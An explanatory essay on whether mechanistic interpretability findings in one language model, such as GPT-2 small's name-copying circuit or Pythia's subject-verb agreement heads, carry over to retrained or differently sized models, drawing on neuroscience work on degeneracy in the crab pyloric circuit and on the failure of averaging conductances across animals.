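# Whether interpretations of one trained model transfer to other models with the same behavior

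## Studying one network and speaking of many

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, in steps a person can follow, how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. They usually work on one network at a time. In the much-cited *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They identified 26 of its 144 attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another) as mainly responsible for completing a sentence with the right person's name.

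Suppose somebody trains GPT-2 small again with the same code and text but different random starting weights. The new model will probably complete the sentences about as well as the old one, but it is much less clear whether it will use similar heads to do so. In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, head 9 in layer 9 copies the name to the output. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 9 in the new model could do something unrelated. Another head may copy the name, several heads may do it together, or the new model may produce the name by a different mechanism.

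Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which other language models are likely to have a circuit found in GPT-2, and what would justify saying so. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, observe that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers typically do not know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, or in a second training run of GPT-2 small. They still want to make general claims, and some of their confidence comes from the universality hypothesis, the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Neuroscience gives a reason to doubt this, since structurally different circuits can produce the same output, a property called degeneracy.

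### The parts of a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Pythia-410M, for example, has about 410 million of them. A training run is one complete training, from random starting weights to the final model. The random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so using the same recipe with two different seeds gives two different runs. Developers often save copies of the weights during a run, called checkpoints.

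Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. At each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that starts as a representation of the token there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and the stream does no processing of its own.

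A layer contains attention heads and MLP neurons (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). The heads carry information between positions. Following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $j$ receives, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights. The shares add up to one and settle where the information comes from. The matrix settles what the head carries across. A neuron, by contrast, works at a single position: it computes one number from the residual stream there and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back in. After the last layer another matrix converts the residual stream into one raw score for each possible next token, its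 logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities.

### Two small tasks

Much of the work on whether circuits recur uses tasks so simple that even weak models can do them. One is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A model can do this by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

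Wang and colleagues score the task by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, such as Mary and John, and ignores every other continuation.

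The other task is subject-verb agreement, as in "The key to the cabinets is". The verb has to match the singular "key", even though the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen et al., 2016) calls such a noun an attractor and uses sentences like this to test LSTMs, an older type of network. The task is appealing because counting which words tend to follow each other will not solve it, since any number of words can stand between subject and verb.

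Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, test subject-verb agreement with minimal pairs, in which "The key to the cabinet" should lead to "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" to "are". A model gets credit for a pair only if it gives the right verb the higher probability in both sentences. Early in training, their models gave the singular verb the higher probability whatever the subject was. That would earn about half the points if each sentence were scored separately, but no model reached 2% when scored by pairs. They also report an agreement gap, the average log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, which is the same kind of measure as the logit difference in IOI.

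*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) scores subject-verb agreement differently. It uses logit difference for IOI, but for agreement it takes the total probability of the verbs that fit the subject minus the total probability of those that don't, because more than one verb can be right. The two papers' agreement results are therefore not on the same scale.

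### Finding the parts that matter

In this field, a circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher thinks is responsible for a task. Researchers get evidence for a circuit mainly by interfering with the network while it runs.

Ablation removes a component and records how the network's behavior changes. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but later parts of the network may depend on its usual average level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they did this. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name belongs in a certain place, but removes information about which name occurs twice.

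*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an interchange intervention as fixing a variable inside a network to the value it would have had on a different input. Many papers call this activation patching, or patching. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The key to the cabinet" but replace one attention head's output with the output that head produced on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", that head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

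Yao and colleagues turn both interventions into percentages. Let $G_b$ be the agreement gap on the original sentences and $G_s$ the gap on their partners with the other subject. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_b} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

In the finished Pythia-1B model, $G_b$ is 3.48 and $G_s$ is −3.48. Ablating one of the model's 128 heads, in layer 13, lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head is 67% necessary. Swapping its output takes the gap to −1.25, most of the way to the partner sentence's value, so the head is 68% sufficient.

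Percentages like these depend partly on how they are measured. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are ablated, so an ablation can make a component look less important than it is in ordinary use. The boundary of a circuit also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Tigges and colleagues feed the model a normal sentence, replace the activity on all connections outside the candidate circuit with activity from a misleading sentence, and look for the smallest circuit that still keeps 80% of the model's performance. A threshold of 90% would give a larger circuit. Circuits from two models therefore need to be compared using the same method and threshold, or the difference may come from the measurement.

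### Pythia and PolyPythias

Comparing models is only informative if one knows how they differ, but most published models differ in many ways, several of them undisclosed. The standard remedy is Pythia, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for this sort of research. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. All were trained on the same English text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, and each model has 154 public checkpoints.

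Each size of Pythia model was originally trained only once, so researchers could not tell whether a property came from the training setup or from the random seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with nine more seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), adding 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Runs with different seeds |
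|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 10 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 10 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 1 |

A new seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting weights and how the training software shuffles documents and packs them into batches. When two of these runs differ, either change could be the cause.

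The runs also show that models with similar scores can behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds on standard multiple-choice tests, except for two runs of the 410M model whose error had spiked suddenly during training. But when they compared individual answers on two of the tests, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs with nearly equal scores were getting partly different questions right. A claim that two models behave alike therefore needs to specify the inputs on which they do, and the IOI and agreement sentences are a very small set of inputs.

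The table has a large gap at the bottom right because the suite has only one run per size above 410 million weights. Repeating the training at those sizes costs too much. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-weight models trained from different seeds, but its makers have not released the checkpoints. Most of what we know about seeds therefore comes from small models.

### Another seed, checkpoint, size or architecture

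Asking whether an interpretation transfers can mean several things. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and researchers can vary these more or less separately.

A second random seed is the mildest change. The architecture is identical and the text comes from the same source, so if a finding fails here, it is hard to see why it should hold in less similar models. The two models also have exactly the same numbered parts, but parts with the same number may not do the same job. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott) gives the example of an invented paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M. If the model is retrained with a new seed, there is basically no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do that job again. A broader finding might still hold, such as that a head with this function exists or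 that it sits in about the same layer.

Head numbers correspond between two checkpoints of one run, since head 7 at step 100,000 developed from head 7 at step 50,000, but a head's function can change. Yao and colleagues found that the leading agreement heads often shift during training while accuracy stays roughly level. Such changes also matter for deployed models because, as Tigges and colleagues point out, most research describes models at the end of their initial training, while companies keep training or fine-tuning the models they deploy.

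Models of different sizes have no one-to-one match between their parts. Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads, while the larger Pythia-1B has 128. A researcher looking for the "same" head in both models therefore has to identify it by what it does or by its relative depth in the network, rather than by its index.

Differences in architecture are the largest, and their effects are the hardest to isolate. Llama and Qwen, two families of language models from different companies, are both transformers but differ in training text, how they split text into tokens and much else, so a failure to transfer between them has many possible causes. Mamba models have no attention heads of the usual kind, so a claim about heads cannot be stated for them, though a claim about the steps of the computation can. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues,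 2026) cites earlier work that found similar mechanisms in transformers and Mamba.

### The cost of starting over

Interpreting a model is slow. In a circuit analysis, according to Ferrando and colleagues, someone has to design the sentences and their altered counterparts, and then someone who knows the task has to inspect the results and decide which parts belong together. Automatic methods help, but those that test each connection by intervening on it need a separate run of the model for each one, which is impractical in large models. Tigges and colleagues used a much faster approximation and still left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because it would have taken too much compute. Shao and colleagues note that most direct circuit discovery has been done on models with around 8 billion weights or fewer. They want to use circuits from small models to predict those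 in larger ones, so that researchers don't have to run the full search each time.

The same problem affects tools that act on a model. Researchers can switch a chat model's refusals on or off by adding or removing a direction in its residual stream. According to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, researchers usually need labeled data from the model they want to control to find the direction, and they repeat the procedure for each new model. If nothing transfers, a safety team that has spent months studying one model's circuits has to start again with the next model.

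## Degeneracy: different circuit parameters, same output

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of parts with different structures to do the same job or produce the same result. The word does not imply decay. Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov (2016), in *Variability of Neuronal Responses*, compare it to a degenerate matrix, which can map different vectors to the same vector.

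The genetic code is the usual first example of degeneracy. A cell builds proteins by reading RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet, or codon, either specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. Four letters give 4³ = 64 codons, but there are only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) gives the example of UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG, which all specify serine. A mutation in the last letter of any of these codons leaves the protein unchanged, so nobody can tell from the protein alone which of them the gene contains.

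Degeneracy differs from redundancy, in which identical parts perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with two boats. The one with two engines is redundant, and the one with sails and oars is degenerate. An empty fuel tank stops both engines, but oars still work when there is no wind. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are degenerate in this sense, because their weights differ from those of the heads they stand in for.

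Degeneracy can also hold between whole systems, as when two boats cross the same lake, one with sails and the other with oars. This is the case that matters for transfer, because someone who has studied only the sailing boat cannot conclude that the other boat has a mast just because it also crosses the lake.

### The pyloric circuit

Neuroscientists know this problem best from the pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters, a handful of neurons that drive rhythmic contractions in part of the stomach. The circuit lies in a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, and keeps up its rhythm after researchers dissect it out and pin it in a dish. Researchers can also find the same neurons in every animal. A crab has exactly one lateral pyloric neuron, for example, so they can compare measurements of it across many crabs. The heads of separately trained transformers have no such match.

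The pacemaker consists of one anterior burster neuron (AB) and two pyloric dilator neurons (PD), which fire almost together because they are electrically connected. The other cells are the lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and several pyloric neurons (PY). In each cycle the pacemaker fires a burst of impulses that inhibits LP and PY, silencing them. When the burst ends, they rebound and fire their own bursts, first LP and then PY, until the pacemaker fires again. The rhythm therefore has three phases, in the order PD, LP, PY. LP recovers sooner than PY because its inhibition comes mostly from AB's fast synapses, while more of PY's comes from PD's slower ones.

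The parameters of such a circuit are mostly conductances. A neuron's membrane contains channels that let particular ions through, and a conductance measures how easily they pass. A membrane conductance belongs to one type of channel in one neuron, and its maximum depends largely on how many of those channels the neuron has. A synaptic conductance belongs to a connection between two neurons. The current that a synapse produces in the receiving neuron is

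$$I = g\, s\,(V - E)$$

where $V$ is the receiving neuron's voltage, $E$ is the voltage at which the current changes direction, and $s$ rises from 0 towards 1 when the sending neuron is active. The maximum conductance $g$ is the strength of the synapse. The maximum conductances play roughly the part that weights play in an artificial network.

### Twenty million model circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set these numbers to get a working rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit of three model neurons, one for AB and PD together, one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons. Each model neuron had eight types of membrane current, and seven synapses connected the three.

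Instead of tuning one good model by hand, they simulated every combination of a fixed set of options. They took five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, choosing versions that behaved like the real cells in isolation but differed widely in their conductances. Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. At 0 nS the synapse is absent, and at 100 nS it all but dictates the receiving neuron's voltage while it is active. The number of combinations is

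$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{cells}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

and simulating them all took several months on a cluster of computers.

Most of the circuits failed. In some, one or more cells stayed silent or fired without pause. Others burst irregularly or in the wrong order, with PY firing before LP. Prinz and colleagues called a circuit "pyloric-like" if all three cells burst periodically, the pacemaker finished before LP began, and LP both began and finished before PY. They also took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle, the duration of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit earned the stricter label "pyloric" if each feature was within two standard deviations of its average across the lobsters.

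| Requirement | Circuits that meet it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Pyloric-like: bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric: all 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from absent to 100 nS. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the pyloric circuits, never exceeded 30 nS, and is also weak in real animals. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with almost the same voltage traces, although every conductance they plot differs at least threefold between them.

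The test was arguably lenient, since it accepted any cycle length from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked a fast, a medium and a slow pyloric circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Within each group, most synapses still varied in strength over the whole range. The choice of pacemaker mattered more, as the three groups used different pacemaker cells.

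Almost any single synapse can take almost any strength in a working circuit, but the combination of strengths matters a great deal. More than 97% of the combinations failed, even though they drew on the same cells and the same set of strengths as the ones that worked. The 2.2% success rate is not an estimate of how likely a growing lobster is to develop a working circuit, because it depends on which strengths the researchers chose to try.

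The variety does not seem unique to this model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes more abstract pyloric circuits produced by simulated evolution. These circuits had similar timing, yet 7 of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

### Differences between real animals

Models can show that many parameter settings would work, but animals might use only a narrow set of them, and finding out requires measurements. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich raised this sort of doubt about Prinz and colleagues' conclusion and questioned whether databases of models can show how animals build their circuits.

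Goaillard and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, recorded the rhythm in 69 crabs. The average cycle ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds across crabs, but the bursts came at nearly the same phase, or fraction of the cycle, in all of them. The start of the PY burst varied the most, and its standard deviation was only 5% of a cycle.

The parameters varied much more. In 22 of these preparations, the strength of the synapse from AB to LP averaged 97 nS (standard deviation 32), and that of the synapse from PD to LP averaged 57 nS (standard deviation 23). One membrane current in LP that is switched on by a hormone-like substance differed almost sixfold across 15 animals. Earlier studies had found two- to fourfold differences between crabs in other membrane currents and in the activity of the genes for their channels. Measurement error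 can't account for most of this variation, because levels of gene activity are similar in the two PD neurons of a single crab but differ between crabs.

Goaillard and colleagues suggested that a parameter might vary either because its exact value makes little difference or because a change in another parameter compensates for it. They found some signs of compensation. Crabs with a strong synapse from AB to LP tended to have a weak one from PD to LP, so the total inhibition varied less than either part.

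A later experiment found that correlations can mislead here. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) measured the inhibitory current that reaches LP in different crabs, then injected artificial versions of it into LP neurons. Changing the features of the current that correlated with the timing of LP's burst had little effect on that timing, while changing the features that varied least between crabs had the most effect. The researchers conclude that crabs keep similar phases by holding the influential features steady, without needing compensation.

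If a parameter varies because it hardly affects the rhythm, an explanation of the rhythm can leave it out and still hold for every crab. If two parameters compensate for each other, an explanation based on the first one's effect in one crab may be wrong for another crab in which the second one is larger. Which parameters vary may also depend on the species. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* (2019) attributes individual differences in the leech heartbeat circuit mainly to synaptic strengths and argues that membrane conductances need not differ at all.

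### More parameters than constraints

Results like these should not be very surprising, because a circuit usually has many more parameters than its output has measured features. The equation $x + y = 10$ has a line of solutions. Adding $x - y = 2$ leaves only one, $x = 6$ and $y = 4$. With a third unknown, the two equations leave a line again.

Yang, Shakil and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal requirements for a neuron to coregulate many properties*, apply this reasoning to neurons. If a neuron can adjust $n_{\text{in}}$ types of channel and has to keep $n_{\text{out}}$ properties at their target values, then in the ordinary case

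$$\text{dimension of the set of solutions} = n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}$$

In a simulated neuron, the pairs of sodium and potassium conductances that made it fire 40 impulses per second formed a curve. The pairs that gave a certain energy efficiency formed another curve, which crossed the first at a single point, so only one pair met both targets. When a third conductance could also vary, the curves became surfaces that met along a line, and many combinations met both targets.

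By the same count, the pyloric model has far more parameters than constraints. Its three neurons have eight membrane conductances each, which with seven synapses makes 31 parameters, the number that *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) also gives. All 15 of Prinz and colleagues' features can be calculated from six numbers: the length of the cycle, the time PD stops, and the times at which LP and PY each start and stop. If these six constraints are independent, the exact solutions near any working circuit form a set with 31 − 6 = 25 dimensions. Accepting a range of values, as Prinz and colleagues did, makes the set larger.

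Fewer combinations of circuit parameters count as equivalent when more properties of the output have to match. Yang and colleagues blocked one potassium current in a neuron from a mouse's hippocampus, which made the neuron fire faster, and then added an artificial current of another type to slow it down again. This restored the original firing rate, but the impulses now came at more regular intervals. Prinz and colleagues point out that fewer of their models might have passed if the models had also had to respond properly to the chemicals that modulate the circuit in a living animal.

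Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, simulated a neuron with three adjustable conductances. At a given level of potassium around the neuron, the settings that produced the same firing pattern formed one connected region. When the potassium level changed, versions of the neuron that had behaved alike could begin to behave differently. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) calls such hidden differences "cryptic" because they appear only when something disturbs the circuit.

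The counting argument applies easily to a language model on a narrow task. A few thousand sentences about Mary and John, or about keys and cabinets, put very few constraints on the weights of Pythia-410M. But the model also had to predict nearly every token of its training text, which gives roughly 700 times as many constraints as weights. So counting alone doesn't show that two models that agreed on all of that text could still differ inside. They could at least differ in the order of their hidden units, because renumbering those units never changes a network's output. Training also doesn't determine every prediction, since the PolyPythias seeds disagree on individual test questions.

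### What the pyloric circuits share

Prinz and colleagues write that similar activity can arise from "widely disparate sets of underlying mechanisms", but by mechanisms they mean combinations of conductances. If "mechanism" instead means the series of steps that produces the rhythm, the circuits' mechanisms are much more alike than their conductances.

Much of the model was fixed before the search. Every pacemaker bursts without input. Every LP and PY cell rebounds after inhibition, with LP cells starting to fire within 250 milliseconds of a weak inhibitory input and PY cells taking 300 to 500. The channels open and close according to the same rules in every model neuron. All seven synapses are inhibitory and connect the same cells in every circuit, although some have a strength of zero. A pacemaker that silences two followers, one of which tends to recover faster, is therefore built into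 the search. A rhythm can also arise without a pacemaker, from cells that take turns inhibiting each other. The search included no circuits whose cells could burst only in that way, so it could not show whether such circuits also pass.

The evidence from crabs has the same limitation. The crabs share cell types and a wiring plan, and the measured differences between them are mostly in strength.

Claims about a single component can still fail to transfer. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, imagines testing a drug that blocks the calcium-dependent potassium current in animals with differently tuned pyloric circuits. It might weaken the rhythm in some and do nothing in others. The cells that Prinz and colleagues used partly support this. Three of the five LP cells have this current and two lack it entirely, and all five appear in circuits that passed. A researcher could correctly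 report that the current shapes LP's firing in one of those circuits, but the report would be false of another circuit with the same wiring and nearly the same rhythm. An explanation based on the pacemaker and the two rebounds would hold for both.

### Parameters, activity and structure

Chervyakov and colleagues classify the pyloric models as a case of parametric degeneracy, in which one network produces similar activity with different parameter values. In dynamical degeneracy, the activity differs but the behavior is the same. Their example is the zebra finch, which has about 8,000 neurons in the part of its brain that controls singing and about seven muscles in its vocal organ. When a similar sound recurs within a song, different neurons may be producing it. In structural degeneracy, different groups of neurons carry out the same function.

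All three could occur in transformers. Models trained from different seeds end up with different weights. They may also have different vectors in their residual streams when they predict the same next token, or rely on different arrangements of heads. Models with different arrangements of heads may or may not use the same algorithm. Two models could both complete the IOI sentences by eliminating the repeated name, but use different heads to do it. Or one model could do that while another directly detects the name that occurs only once.

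The pyloric results give good reason to expect that a retrained GPT-2 small will have different weights, and some reason to expect that the same kind of component will matter more in one run than in another. They are weak evidence about whether the new model will go through the same steps, because Prinz and colleagues gave each cell its role before running any simulations, whereas no head in GPT-2 small has a role when training starts.

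## How neuroscience studies circuits that differ between individuals

Measuring many conductances in one neuron is hard, so modelers have often combined measurements from several animals. They measure one current in some crabs and a second current in others, then set each conductance in the model to its average. Prinz and colleagues pointed out that this treats differences between animals as experimental noise. That is reasonable if all crabs have roughly the same conductances, but if each crab has its own working combination, the average of those combinations may not work at all.

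### Why the average may fail

Suppose that a circuit works only if two conductances satisfy $g_1 \times g_2 = 4$. An animal with the values (1, 4) has a working circuit, and so does an animal with (4, 1). Their average is (2.5, 2.5), which gives 6.25 and fails. More generally, if the first conductance is $a$ in one animal and $b$ in the other, the averaged circuit has the product

$$\frac{a+b}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{a}+\frac{4}{b}\right) = 4 + \frac{(a-b)^2}{ab}$$

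which is too large unless the two animals are identical. If the requirement were $g_1 + g_2 = 5$, the same two animals would average perfectly well, since 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The solutions to the sum lie on a straight line, and the average of points on a line is also on the line. The solutions to the product lie on a curve, and the average falls off it. Averaging the logarithms would rescue the product, because it gives (2, 2), but a researcher would have to know the rule already to choose that method.

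Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found that averaging the conductances of neurons that behave alike can produce a model neuron that behaves differently. They first measured three potassium conductances in one identified neuron from 22 crabs and found that each varied about three- to fourfold. To imitate such data, they simulated 2,000 neurons, each with five randomly chosen conductances. Of these, 164 fired exactly one impulse at the top of each slow wave of voltage. They treated these 164 as if they were recordings of the same neuron in different animals and averaged each conductance. A neuron simulated with the averages fired three impulses per burst instead of one.

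The table compares this average with three of the neurons used to calculate it. The potassium conductance shown is the delayed rectifier, which helps reset the cell's voltage after an impulse. Both conductances are in millisiemens per square centimeter.

| Model neuron | Sodium | Potassium | Impulses per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
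| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A neuron needs enough sodium current to start a second impulse and enough potassium current to recover from the first. A neuron short of either fires only once. On a plot of sodium conductance against potassium conductance, the single-impulse neurons therefore form an L, with one arm where sodium is low and the other where potassium is low. Their average lies between the arms, where both conductances are large enough for more impulses. Golowasch and colleagues tried 500 more combinations within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% fired once per burst.

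The distribution of each conductance had a single peak at low values, with no sign of two separate groups. The L appears only when someone plots both conductances from each cell, so measuring sodium in one set of crabs and potassium in another would miss it. Golowasch and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several components in the same animal, although this is technically difficult.

Averaging sometimes works. In the same simulations, the average of all the neurons that fired two impulses per burst also fired two, and the same was true for the groups that fired more. Golowasch and colleagues did not know how often averaging fails in real biological systems. A modeler can check by simulating the averaged neuron, but if it behaves wrongly, either the averaging or measurement errors could be the cause.

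### Populations of models

Marder and Taylor (2011), in *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks*, argue that researchers should represent a population of animals with a population of models instead of one generic model. Lamb and Calabrese (2012) draw the same conclusion from several species and networks in which parameters differ two- to fivefold between animals.

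The researcher supplies the circuit's equations, a range for each parameter, and criteria taken from recordings, and gets a collection of parameter sets that all meet the criteria. The researcher can then check a claim about how the circuit works in every set, and can limit general claims about the circuit to those that hold in all of them.

Prinz and colleagues found their population by trying every combination on a grid, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of parameters grows. Even two values for each of 31 parameters would give more than two billion combinations. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, searched for solutions instead. They scored each simulated pyloric rhythm by its distance from the target, with penalties for the wrong frequency, burst length or delay between cells.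 A genetic algorithm started from 1,000 random parameter sets and, over 300 generations, favored the sets with good scores and varied them. Repeating this process gave 100 model circuits. Each has 34 conductances, with nine in the membrane of each of its three neurons and one for each of its seven synapses.

The circuits had similar rhythms but produced them with different currents. Fournier and colleagues show two of the circuits in detail. In one, the calcium-dependent potassium current contributes almost nothing to the PY neuron's activity, while in the other it contributes visibly. The two circuits' pacemakers also differ in how much a neuromodulator-activated current contributes.

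If the criteria for selecting a population of model circuits are too loose, the population will include circuits that no animal would have. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues fitted a simulated neuron with eight parameters. When their only criterion was the number of impulses, they got neurons that fired the right number of impulses at the wrong times. Adding six measures of the voltage narrowed the set of solutions and brought the simulated voltage much closer to the target.

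Strict criteria can also limit how far a result generalizes. Fournier and colleagues required a clear voltage gap between the slow wave and the impulses on top of it, and used only models whose disturbed rhythms their automatic classifier could sort with at least 95% accuracy. Both choices are reasonable, but a result that holds in all 100 models may not hold in models that these filters excluded.

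The search may also overlook solutions. Gonçalves and colleagues compared their method with a genetic algorithm on the eight-parameter neuron. The genetic algorithm's best solutions fitted the data just as well but came from small parts of the region where solutions exist. Fournier and colleagues used a different genetic algorithm on a different model and ran it many times, so their population may be more representative. Still, a claim that holds for every solution a search found may not hold for the solutions it missed.

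### Looking for compensation

If two conductances satisfy $g_1 \times g_2 = 4$, one is low when the other is high. This relationship is more informative than the fact that both usually lie between 1 and 4. Researchers look for such compensation by measuring several parameters in each individual and computing the correlations between them. One reason Marder and Taylor give for building populations of models is that they may reveal unsuspected compensation.

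A strong correlation can mislead, as Anwar and colleagues found when they tested correlations between the input to LP and its timing. A missing correlation can mislead too. Suppose a circuit needs $g_1 \times g_2 \times g_3 = 8$, and consider four individuals that all satisfy this:

| Individual | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

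Across the four individuals, $g_1$ and $g_2$ have zero correlation because a low $g_1$ occurs with a low $g_2$ as often as with a high one. But in A and B, which have the same $g_3$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ compensate for each other perfectly. Including C and D obscures this relationship because $g_3$ compensates in them instead.

Researchers may have to hold all other parameters constant to see compensation between two of them. This is practically impossible in animals, because it would require crabs that are identical in 29 conductances and differ in only two. It is possible in a model if the researchers know all the working combinations and not just a sample of them.

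### Inferring the whole set of solutions

Bayesian inference is a way of estimating that whole set. It starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, which states how plausible each combination of parameters $\theta$ is before anyone looks at the recording. It ends with a posterior $p(\theta \mid x)$, which states how plausible each combination is given the features $x$ of the recording. Bayes' rule connects them:

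$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

$p(x \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a circuit with parameters $\theta$ would produce those features. It is too hard to compute for most detailed models of neurons. Researchers can simulate the circuit, but to compute the likelihood they would have to add up all the ways random noise could produce the same features.

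Gonçalves and colleagues avoid this problem by training a neural network, which they use only as a statistical tool. They draw a random combination of parameters from the prior, simulate the circuit, and measure the features of its output. They repeat this many times, then train the network to take in the features from a simulation and output a probability distribution over parameters, with high probability on the parameters that produced those features. Finally, they give the network the features of a real recording, and it outputs an estimate of the posterior.

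They applied this to the pyloric model with all 31 of its conductances free to vary, whereas Prinz and colleagues had chosen from a few ready-made neurons. Under the prior, most synapses could have any strength from 0.01 to 1,000 nS. They described the recording, which came from a crab, with Prinz and colleagues' 15 features plus three that excluded bursts with unnatural voltage plateaus. They ran 18.5 million simulations, and all three cells burst in only 174,000, less than 1%. They trained the network on those alone because many of the features are undefined when a cell doesn't burst. A grid with five values per conductance would have needed about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ simulations.

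Most conductances could take a wide range of values, as Prinz and colleagues had found. But when Gonçalves and colleagues drew each conductance separately from its own plausible range, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. A list of conductances with accurate error bars would therefore still describe the working circuits badly.

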